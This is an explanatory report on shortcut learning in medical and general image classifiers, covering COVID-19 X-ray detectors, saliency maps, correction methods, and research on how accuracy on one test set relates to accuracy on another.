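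The best-documented example comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers built thousands of AI systems to detect the disease in chest X-rays and CT scans. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes how Alex DeGrave and Joseph Janizek, doctoral students at the University of Washington, recreated and audited hundreds of such models.

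These detectors are no longer used, and few patients ever depended on one. DeGrave told the university's Allen School (2021) that clinical use was probably rare or nonexistent, because hospitals usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. There is evidence that one model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, possibly only for research.

### Sick patients from one source, healthy patients from another

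Because COVID-19 was new, X-rays of it were scarce. Many developers took their positive images from GitHub-COVID, a public collection of pictures from scientific articles and websites, and their negative images from ChestX-ray14. The ChestX-ray14 images all came from one American hospital, the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and were collected no later than 2015.

Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as lettering style, cropping or how technicians positioned patients, therefore predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this near worst-case confounding. A model that recognised only the source would classify every image correctly, with an AUROC of 1, in training and on a random test set from the same collection.

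Milder confounding can also produce a respectable score. Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 X-rays, 300 of them from patients with pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 1,000 with only 10. A model that looks at nothing but the hospital's marker, and scores every image from A above every image from B, has an AUROC of

(300/310 × 990/1,690) + ½ × (300/310 × 700/1,690 + 10/310 × 990/1,690) ≈ 0.57 + 0.21 = 0.78

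The first term covers pairs with an ill patient from A and a healthy one from B, which the model ranks correctly. The rest covers pairs from the same hospital, which are ties and count as half. Within each hospital the model's AUROC is 0.5, so it can't help the doctors there tell ill patients from healthy ones.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a case, reported by Zech and colleagues in 2018, in which a network for detecting pneumonia based its predictions on image markers that differed between hospitals. Pneumonia was more common at some of those hospitals than at others. The COVID-19 collections had the same problem two years later in a more extreme form, because their ill and healthy patients came from entirely separate sources.

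### Half the performance lost on outside images

DeGrave and colleagues built one dataset the usual way and another that they expected to be cleaner. These are the collections they drew on, before they excluded side views and images of patients lying down.

| | With COVID-19 | Without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | GitHub-COVID: 408 images of 262 patients, from articles and websites | ChestX-ray14: 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, from one US hospital |
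| Dataset II | BIMCV-COVID-19+: 1,596 images of 1,015 patients, from several hospitals around Valencia, Spain | PadChest: 96,270 images of 63,939 patients, from one hospital in the same region |

Only about 0.4% of the images in the first row show COVID-19, so accuracy would reveal little here. The researchers used AUROC.

DeGrave and colleagues' main model was DenseNet-121, a convolutional neural network, which detects small local patterns and combines them into larger ones. Several published COVID-19 detectors used the same design. The researchers trained the model first on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and then on X-rays. They kept each patient's images in the same part of the data so the model could not score well by recognising people.

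The models trained on Dataset I did very well on held-out images from that dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so a fall from 1.00 to 0.75 would be a loss of half.

Models trained on Dataset II also did well on their own test images and poorly on the other dataset, even though Dataset II's images all came from one Spanish region and one research team had published them. The images of ill and healthy patients still came from separate archives, with different hospitals and different years.

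Other researchers found similar drops in released models. *Unveiling COVID-19 from CHEST X-Ray with Deep Learning* reports that COVID-Net had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on images from the collection used to train it and 0.55 on an outside dataset, where it labelled almost everyone as having COVID-19. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) reports that three detectors with AUROCs above 0.93 on COVIDx, a popular public test set, could not distinguish between the diagnoses on realistic images from a hospital.

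Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) make the clearest comparison in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. They trained one model on COVIDx, which combines images from different sources, and another on a similar number of images from Henry Ford Health in Michigan. The Henry Ford patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals in the same months, and each label came from a laboratory test within a week of the X-ray. The figures are AUROCs.

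| Training data | Own test set | Wisconsin | Spain | US multi-hospital archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Anyone choosing by the internal score would have picked the COVIDx model, which was barely better than chance everywhere else. Its perfect score should have been a warning, because the model trained on comparable patients scored far lower.

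*A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) found the same stability in a Henry Ford model, with an AUROC of 0.82 on later patients from Henry Ford and 0.79 to 0.82 at outside sites. But although the model generalised well, it was too weak for the job, because at its fixed threshold it detected only about half of the infected patients, both at Henry Ford and elsewhere. An infection confirmed by a laboratory test isn't always visible on an X-ray, so the model may not have been able to detect many more.

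### Tracing the loss to letters and shoulders

A drop in performance at a new hospital doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues checked several other explanations. Large networks might be especially prone to picking up irrelevant detail, so the researchers tried a smaller network and a logistic regression, but the drop remained. It also remained when they trained the model to recognise COVID-19 alone instead of 15 conditions at once.

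The two datasets might also have used different definitions of the disease. Images printed in medical articles tend to show obvious lung damage, while the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test and sometimes clear lungs. The researchers relabelled the Spanish images, counting only those in which a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19 as positive, but the gap still didn't close.

They then used saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how much it contributed to the prediction. Their method, Expected Gradients, gradually changes a reference image into the patient's image and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the letter that technicians place on an X-ray to show left or right, as well as arrows, image corners and the diaphragm, none of which radiologists routinely use to diagnose COVID-19.

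A saliency map shows which parts of an image affect a model's output, but not which features of those parts matter. To identify the features, the researchers trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network alters images and another is trained to distinguish the altered images from real ones. It learned to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and positive into negative. It clouded or cleared the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The detectors usually assigned the altered images to the new class.

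Because the generated images changed lungs and markings together, the researchers also edited single features by hand. They swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The model's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. Only four raised the negative image's odds as much as the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's odds as much.

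Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 about 700-fold. These edits show that an irrelevant feature can dominate a prediction but, with so few images, they don't show how often the models' ordinary predictions depended on such features.

The same kind of edit exposed a shortcut in a skin-cancer classifier. Sciforce's *Why Your Computer Vision Model Struggles in the Real World* (2026), an article by a software company, describes the experiment without naming the original study. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.89 on a standard benchmark. Some benign training images, but no malignant ones, contained a coloured calibration patch. When researchers pasted a patch beside malignant lesions, the model labelled 69.5% of them benign.

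After the researchers removed the patches from the training data and retrained the model, it still labelled 33.5% of the cancers with a pasted patch as benign. Sciforce takes this as a sign that the shortcut remained, but the article doesn't report how many of these cancers each model missed without a patch. Any classifier misses some cancers, so the remaining errors may have had little to do with the patches.

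Some shortcuts aren't confined to one part of the image, so a saliency map can't highlight them and an editor can't cut them out. Zhang and colleagues looked for differences in contrast and sharpness, which vary with the X-ray machine and its software. They took 46,894 normal X-rays from before the pandemic, split them at random and altered the contrast or sharpness of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart could learn only that alteration.

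The researchers then applied these networks to COVID-19 datasets. On COVIDx, the sharpness network separated infected from uninfected patients with an AUROC of 0.84 and the contrast network with 0.81, although neither had trained on COVID-19 images. On three collections that medical professionals had assembled, the AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. Developers can run this check on a dataset before training a detector on it, but it finds only the shortcuts they thought to test for.

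### Shortcuts that still work at the next hospital

Testing at a new hospital reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front), and the networks also performed well on outside images. If men have COVID-19 more often than women at two hospitals, a detector that relies partly on sex will score better than chance at both. The shift in shoulder position also appeared in both datasets.

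The researchers conclude from this that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease. Half of the performance was lost on outside images, and shortcuts could explain some of the rest. They did not measure how much, so "a minority" is a reasonable inference rather than a measurement. The warning about shortcuts holds whatever the exact share, as it does for the antibiotic orders in Epic's first sepsis model.

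Chest drains are another cue that works almost anywhere. A drain is a tube that treats a collapsed lung, so patients who have one have usually been diagnosed already. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.94 in images with drains and 0.77 in images without them. The network did worse on untreated patients, for whom a detector would be most useful.

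### Encoding a cue and relying on it

Developers of medical imaging software now often take a foundation model, which has already been trained on broad data, and adapt it to their own task. Pedersen and colleagues looked for shortcuts in one such model, MedCLIP, which learned from X-rays and medical reports. They attached simple classifiers at 17 points inside its image network to see how its confidence developed from layer to layer.

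For collapsed lungs, the final classifier had an AUROC of 0.840 in images with drains and 0.812 in images without. Its confidence rose sharply in the late layers, where small, local shortcuts had taken effect in an earlier experiment with artificial cues. This at most suggests that the classifier used drains as a shortcut, because confidence also rose for ill patients without drains, and the drain labels for healthy patients came from another model. The researchers examined five images in detail and found an unlabelled drain in three.

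A network can detect a cue without basing its diagnosis on it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied this in a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses components called attention heads to control how much each patch contributes at each step. One of the network's 144 heads concentrated on the text in the corner in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. When the researchers painted over the corner with realistic tissue, that head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in those 123 images and stayed the same in the others.

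They then switched the head off in a version trained to diagnose X-rays. Only 10 of the 200 predictions changed, and the rate was no higher for images with corner text (4.9%) than for the rest (5.2%). Switching off three suspicious heads changed 10% of predictions, and these changes weren't concentrated in the images with corner text either.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other heads must carry the same information, which would hide the shortcut from tests of the model's output. Their results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the model detects the text but doesn't use it for the diagnosis. The head already focused on corner text in a version trained only on everyday photographs, so this focus can't have started as a shortcut for diagnosing disease. DeGrave and colleagues tested reliance on markings more directly by editing them by hand and measuring the effect on the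 diagnosis.

In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies of adapted foundation models. They could confirm independent external validation, a basic test on outside data, in only 173 of them, about a quarter. Only 10 reported any evidence on calibration or uncertainty.

### Heatmaps as a warning beside each prediction

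Saliency maps helped to expose the COVID-19 detectors' reliance on X-ray markings, and some guidance on trustworthy medical AI recommends such explanations as a safeguard in daily use. The hope is that doctors will distrust a prediction when the map highlights the wrong part of the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether the maps contain the information doctors would need to do this.

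Researchers trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on the NIH archive and tested them on images from that archive, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions about 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart. Depending on the model and the site, 47% to 66% of the flagged findings were false alarms.

For each flag, the researchers measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest. They compared this with a simple measure of confidence, the distance between the model's score and its threshold. The table gives the probability that each measure ranks a correct flag from the DenseNet-121 above a false one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

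| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map concentrated on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Distance from the threshold | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

The maps did not help detect errors at NIH or Stanford, and in Hanoi they were less useful than confidence. Adding the map measure to a confidence-based error detector made it slightly worse in Hanoi. At NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so an error detector tuned there treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, concentration was instead a sign that the flag was correct. Chapagai and colleagues think much of this reversal reflects a different mix of findings at each hospital.

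The weak result makes sense for this kind of network. The evidence in its map, added up over the whole image, is proportional to the score, apart from a constant. A confident false alarm therefore comes from strong evidence, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct flag. A map centred on a chest drain would also pass this test, because the drain is in the chest.

Keeping only the more confident half of the DenseNet's flags in Hanoi helped modestly, cutting the share of false ones from 57% to 42%. The choice of threshold mattered more for some diseases. With thresholds set at NIH, the model's sensitivity to fluid in the lungs fell from 0.424 at NIH to 0.008 at Stanford, although its AUROC for that finding was still 0.83. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would not have known that the model missed almost every case.

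None of this contradicts the audit of the COVID-19 detectors, which used saliency maps to find suspicious patterns across many images and then tested those patterns by editing images. Janizek told the Allen School that a model can appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, with its problems becoming clear only over many. A doctor looking at one patient's map could be misled in the same way. Chapagai and colleagues did not study how radiologists would use the maps.

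Generated images may be more useful for predicting whether a model will perform worse in a new setting. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to redraw a patient's X-ray as if another manufacturer's scanner had taken it. Across 18 models trained to detect pneumonia, the change in performance on these images had a correlation of 0.93 with the change on real images from the other scanner. The correlation was 0.30 for the best of the simple alterations that testers often use, such as sharpening or blurring.

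The generated images were less reliable for ranking the models from most to least affected, and for mammograms they underestimated the drop in performance. The generator also needs example images from the new scanner, though without diagnostic labels. Collecting these still takes much less work than collecting a labelled test set for every disease and every machine.

### Removing a shortcut

The most dependable remedy is to collect the data differently. DeGrave and Janizek advise every participating hospital to contribute patients both with and without the disease, as Henry Ford did, and want clinicians to help identify likely confounders. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents a free tool that standardises large collections and picks out images for a person to review. Adding more data doesn't necessarily reduce shortcut learning, according to the paper's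 introduction.

Developers who can't collect new data can try to correct for shortcuts during training. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several methods for detecting fluid around the lungs on a deliberately skewed set of chest X-rays. In 95% of the training images, the patient's sex matched the diagnosis, so nearly all the ill patients were of one sex and nearly all the healthy ones of the other. They then reversed this pattern in a test set. The last column shows how accurately a simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from the features meant for the diagnosis, where 50% is chance.

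| Training method | AUROC, original test set | AUROC, pattern reversed | Sex recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Rebalancing plus separation | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |

Rebalancing trains the network more often on rare combinations of sex and diagnosis, until sex no longer predicts the diagnosis. Adversarial training penalises features that reveal the patient's sex. Separation divides the network's features into one set for the diagnosis and another for sex, and penalises statistical dependence between the two sets.

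The ordinarily trained model did worse than chance once the pattern reversed, and rebalancing, the simplest correction, recovered nearly all of the loss. The table also shows that models can encode the patient's sex about equally well but rely on it to different degrees. Sex could be predicted about as well from the adversarially trained model's features as from the rebalanced model's, but the adversarial model lost far more performance when the pattern reversed.

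All of these methods require the developer to know the cue in advance and have a label for it on each training image. Rebalancing also requires some images that break the pattern, so that it can repeat them. In this case, those were the 5% of images in which sex and diagnosis didn't match. A developer who combined GitHub-COVID with the NIH archive had no such images. Janizek told the Allen School that the available corrections don't work when the data source and the diagnosis match perfectly.

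Delzer and Bender compared correction methods under conditions closer to practice, with little data and very few exceptions. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds generated images to the training set to break the link between the cue and the label, was the most consistent. Many of the other methods need labels showing which images contain the cue. Adding these by hand is often impractical, and an automated tool that groups similar saliency maps performed poorly when exceptions were very rare. The shortage of exceptions also affects the choice of settings. If a developer holds back part of such a dataset to compare corrected models, that part may contain only a handful of images on which models with and without the shortcut would give different answers.

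## Whether accuracy on one test set predicts accuracy on another

In the COVID-19 experiments, a detector with a perfect score on its own test set did worse on every other test set than a detector that had scored 0.78 on its own. But the two were trained on different datasets and scored on different test sets, so their scores weren't really comparable. Developers more often choose between models trained on the same data and scored on the same test set, and accuracy is a much better guide to that choice. The best-known evidence for this comes from experiments with image classifiers published between 2019 and 2021.

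### The ImageNet test, rebuilt

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers had competed on its test images for almost ten years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new test set of 10,000 images in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They copied the original procedure as closely as they could, taking pictures from the same website and a similar period, giving paid online workers the original instructions, and removing wrong labels by hand. These are some of the models they tested on both sets.

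| Model | Original test | New test | Rank, original and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1, 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4, 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21, 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43, 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64, 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65, 65 |

Accuracy fell by 10 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. NASNet-A overtook PNASNet, which had led by less than half a point.

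With 10,000 images, chance accounts for only about one percentage point either way. The newest models had the most opportunity to benefit from years of tuning to the same test images, yet they lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. Recht and colleagues therefore conclude that tuning is unlikely to explain the drop, though they can't rule out that it inflated every model's score by the same amount.

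They think instead that the new images were slightly harder. They measured this by the share of workers who had picked each image as an example of its category, which averaged 71% for the original test images and 73% for the new set. When the researchers drew another set from the same pool with an average of 85%, accuracy was only 3 points below the original. On a third set, with an average of 93%, it was 2 points above. All three sets had correct labels, yet accuracy varied between them by as much as the whole gap between the best and worst convolutional networks developed after AlexNet.

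*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) also attributes much of the drop in accuracy on new test sets to a larger share of confusing images, which have features that the model associates with other categories. For example, a model might associate a sea background with ships.

### Reading a score off the line

Recht and colleagues plotted each model as a point, with its original accuracy on the horizontal axis and its new accuracy on the vertical one. The points lie close to a straight line:

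new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

A model with 82% on the original test should therefore get about 71% on the new one (1.11 × 82 − 20.2 = 70.8).

The formula is less accurate for weak models. It predicts 18.8% for Fisher vectors, an older method that scored 24.1%. Researchers usually get a better fit by plotting both accuracies on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Improving from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, covers the same distance on this scale as improving from 50% to 64%. A probit line drawn through only two models in the table, AlexNet and NASNet-A, predicts 25.0% for Fisher vectors and 67.1% for ResNet-152, which scored 67.0%.

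Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for lines relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on a new one, across more than 3,000 trained models and many kinds of distribution shift. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on the new test set that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

| Original data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
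| CIFAR-10, small images in ten categories | A rebuilt CIFAR-10 test | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet test | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-drawn objects | Changed lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras at new locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 63 | 0.536 |

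The lines hold for a surprisingly wide range of models and training choices. On CIFAR-10, logistic regression and nearest-neighbour methods fell on the same line as modern neural networks. Training on as little as 1% of the images, or stopping early, only moved a model along that line.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple account of how this could happen, while warning that it may not be the true explanation. Give every image a difficulty and every model a skill, and let the chance of a right answer depend only on the difference between the two. If the difficulties in a test follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a model with skill s has

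accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ reverses the probit conversion. On the probit scale, accuracy on each test then rises in a straight line with skill, so accuracy on one test is also a straight-line function of accuracy on the other. A harder test lowers every model's score but leaves their order alone.

This account assumes that the same images are hard for all models, and that a more skilled model is never worse on any image. Shortcuts can break that assumption. A model that relies heavily on grass to recognise cows may be the most accurate model on images of cows in fields and the least accurate on images of cows on sand. Miller and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified setting in which the direction of the shift is random and unrelated to what the models learned. If an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift, their accuracies may no longer fall on a line.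 A shift that makes a shortcut fail is more like the adversary's choice than a random shift, because it changes exactly the feature that the models use.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues use the line as a baseline in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). A model's effective robustness is its accuracy on the new test minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its original score. For example, the line predicts 71% on the rebuilt ImageNet test for a model that scored 82% on the original. If the model scored 74% on the new images, its effective robustness would be about 3 points.

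The measure separates resistance to a shift from general quality. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The first is more robust in the sense that it loses less accuracy, but the second is still the better choice to deploy because it is right slightly more often in the new setting.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that most techniques meant to improve robustness had little or no effect on accuracy under natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied data helped repeatedly. The paper used the trend among standard models to predict each model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on the original test set. The best models listed that were trained on more data beat this prediction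 by 1 to 2 points, while the drop they were meant to prevent was over 10 points. One network trained on 300 million images scored slightly below its prediction.

A model can be more accurate on a second test than its accuracy on the first predicts, and still be a poor choice. This margin is called effective robustness. On a test using neighbouring video frames, it averaged 6.7 points for adversarially trained models, which learn from images altered to fool them. But ResNet-50 networks trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network with ordinary training.

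### The ranking carries over better than the score

This evidence supports Moritz Hardt's view that model rankings carry over to new tests much better than scores do. The best ImageNet models lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy even on a new test built to be as similar as possible to the original. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test, on which models lost 3 to 15 points.

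A developer can't use the line to predict a model's accuracy on new data without first testing several models on that data. A hospital with enough labelled cases to do that could just test the model it wanted to buy. Miller and colleagues suggest that a line found for one shift makes it reasonable to expect a line for similar shifts. That would help with choosing a model, but it would not determine the slope of the new line.

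Even the ranking of models by accuracy sometimes changes from one test set to another. Camelyon17 tests whether models can find tumours in tissue images of breast-cancer patients from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, Miller and colleagues found accuracies at the new hospital from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. They also found a weak linear relationship between accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 images and accuracy on the same images with random noise added (R² = 0.44). The R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images. They say that not all shifts have linear trends and that researchers should not work only on in-distribution accuracy.

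### Subsets where the better model does worse

Averages can hide a reversal even when the line fits well. Suppose we test two models on 100 new images, and the first was more accurate on the original test.

| New images | First model right | Second model right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with misleading backgrounds | 5 | 10 |
| 50 easy ones | 45 | 45 |
| 30 others | 25 | 12 |
| All 100 | 75 | 67 |

The first model is better overall, as the line would predict, but it does worse on the images with misleading backgrounds.

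Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to find such groups without knowing beforehand what they have in common. They train between 710 and 4,200 models on each dataset, then record every model's in-distribution accuracy and which of the new examples it gets right. A search then looks for a subset of a fixed size S in which the two accuracies are as negatively correlated as possible. Checking every subset is impossible, so the search gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce

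correlation + λ × (S − sum of weights)²

where λ sets the penalty for straying from the chosen size.

Across models, the correlation between accuracy on the original test set and accuracy at one new wildlife-camera location was 0.89 on all 6,122 images from that location, but −0.77 on a selected subset of 1,000. Many of the excluded images resembled the training data, such as a daylight photo of a bobcat in the middle of the frame. The selected images included infrared photos and photos of partly hidden animals.

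For each dataset, the next table gives the largest subset the researchers found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it.

| New data | Examples | Share in subset | Correlation, all | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 75% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
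| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 50% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 40% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 25% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

These shares, from 6% to 75%, can overstate how many examples better models do worse on. A subset keeps its negative correlation when the search adds examples that all the models handle equally well. In the invented test above, the first two groups make up 70 of the 100 images, and the first model gets 50 of them right against the second model's 55, but it does worse on only 20 images. Likewise, the 75% for chest X-rays is the size of the largest group with a negative average trend, and the share of patients for whom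 better models do worse could be much smaller.

Salaudeen and colleagues write that using rank correlations leaves their conclusions unchanged. This is true for the X-rays and the comments, but the rank correlation is positive for the sketches and for hospital 5, so a few unusual models may be producing the reversal in those two cases.

Rank correlations also weaken the case for accuracy on the line. Across all the new VLCS images, the ordinary correlation is 0.95 but the rank correlation is only 0.61. For hospital 5, the figures are 0.80 and 0.48. A few very poor models can make a linear fit look strong while the ranking of the others remains uncertain.

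### Whether a search will always find a bad subset

A search through tens of thousands of examples could find a reversal in pure noise. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues choose the subset using 60% of the models, tune the search on another 20%, and report the correlation for the remaining 20%. A pattern that came from chance errors by the first group of models should disappear in the last.

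Models of the same type tend to make the same mistakes, so the researchers also kept families of networks apart, for example by choosing images with one family and testing another on them. In the chest X-ray example they report, the negative correlation weakened but remained. Random subsets of the same size mostly kept the positive correlation of the full data. Choosing the images that looked least like the training data did not produce the reversals either.

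Another possible explanation is that the subsets contain only hard cases that every model gets wrong. To check, the researchers took the examples that models misclassified most often. For the 1,000 hardest X-rays, the correlation was 0.00, compared with −0.93 for OODSelect's 1,000. This comparison is weak evidence, because if nearly every model fails on nearly every image, the models' accuracies differ too little to show a correlation. Larger subsets make a better test. With 7,500 X-rays, the correlation was −0.44 for the hardest and −0.98 for OODSelect's, so difficulty alone can't explain the result. For hospital 5, however, the two correlations were almost identical at 5,000 images (−0.44 and −0.43).

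Together, these controls make chance a poor explanation for the X-ray and comment results, but they don't establish that shortcuts are the cause. The X-ray collections also differ in their labelling guidelines, and a model that has learned one set of guidelines very well would be marked wrong more often on images that the new hospital's guidelines label differently.

It is also hard to describe what the images in a subset have in common. A label for miscellaneous pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, was only slightly more common among the chosen X-rays (68% against 61%). For the photographs, the researchers asked other AI models to describe what the chosen images shared. One model described a set of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people as "x-ray or radiographic", and the researchers call the results inconsistent. A hospital therefore couldn't use the subset to decide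 which of its patients need a second opinion.

The reversals may also occur only in models trained on one narrow collection. Among general vision-language models tested without any training on the task, those with higher in-distribution accuracy also did better on the chosen subsets, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because either both sets of images were new to these models or both were already in their training data. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, raise the same problem of test information leaking into evaluations meant to use unseen data.

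### Reversals without a search

Some evidence comes from whole test sets and so avoids the objection about subsets. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data, with ten random starting points. For nearly all of the ten networks, the retrained versions that were more accurate on familiar hospitals tended to be less accurate on the new one. The differences in accuracy on familiar hospitals were small, but the pattern became obvious when the researchers used a training method that pushes models to rely on different features.

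In four of five further datasets, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower accuracy on data from a different distribution, to varying degrees. In two of these, a developer who kept the version of the model with the best in-distribution accuracy would have missed the version that did best on the other data.

Earlier studies had compared many network designs, usually at a fixed point in training. Teney and colleagues show that the inverse pattern disappears from their own results when they plot them that way, with all ten networks on one chart and only the longest-trained version of each. They conclude that past studies had sampled too narrow a range of models. Their own sample is also unrepresentative, because they deliberately produced unusual models, and a developer choosing among ordinary ones may rarely face such a strong trade-off.

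### What a benchmark with a line can test

Benchmarks for generalisation train models on data from some sources and test them on another. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, such a benchmark reliably checks for shortcuts when the misleading cue points the other way in the new data or becomes much less informative. Benchmarks that meet this condition do not show accuracy on the line. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) audited leading datasets and found that most do show it, which suggests that these datasets can't measure resistance to shortcuts.

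Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses chest drains to illustrate the problem, since they work as a cue for collapsed lungs at almost any hospital. *Spawrious* (2023) criticizes WILDS, a widely used collection that supplied several of the datasets above, on similar grounds. The WILDS satellite test, for instance, uses pictures from later years but doesn't reverse the misleading patterns in the training data.

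The argument becomes circular if every benchmark where accuracy on one test set predicts accuracy on another counts as badly designed, because then no benchmark could provide evidence that shortcuts are rare. Some researchers have argued that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds on new data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues answer that an association can hold almost everywhere and still harm the people it doesn't fit, as with assumptions about gender and occupation.

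Much of the disagreement is about which kind of distribution shift a model will meet. Miller and colleagues found a real linear relationship between accuracy on the original test set and accuracy on shifted ones, which is useful when new data differ from the old in ways similar to those they studied. It is little help in predicting whether a model will detect a collapsed lung in a patient without a chest drain. Stanford HAI accepts that ordinary benchmarking works well most of the time, but recommends against relying on it for medical diagnosis and bias detection.

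Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best correction methods on one benchmark designed around shortcuts often did poorly on another. They advise developers to use the benchmark that most resembles their own problem. The benchmarks may disagree partly because models come to rely on shortcuts in more than one way. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) identifies two separate mechanisms even in very simple tasks. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared test sets for question-answering models and found that the test sets differ greatly in how well they reveal known shortcuts.

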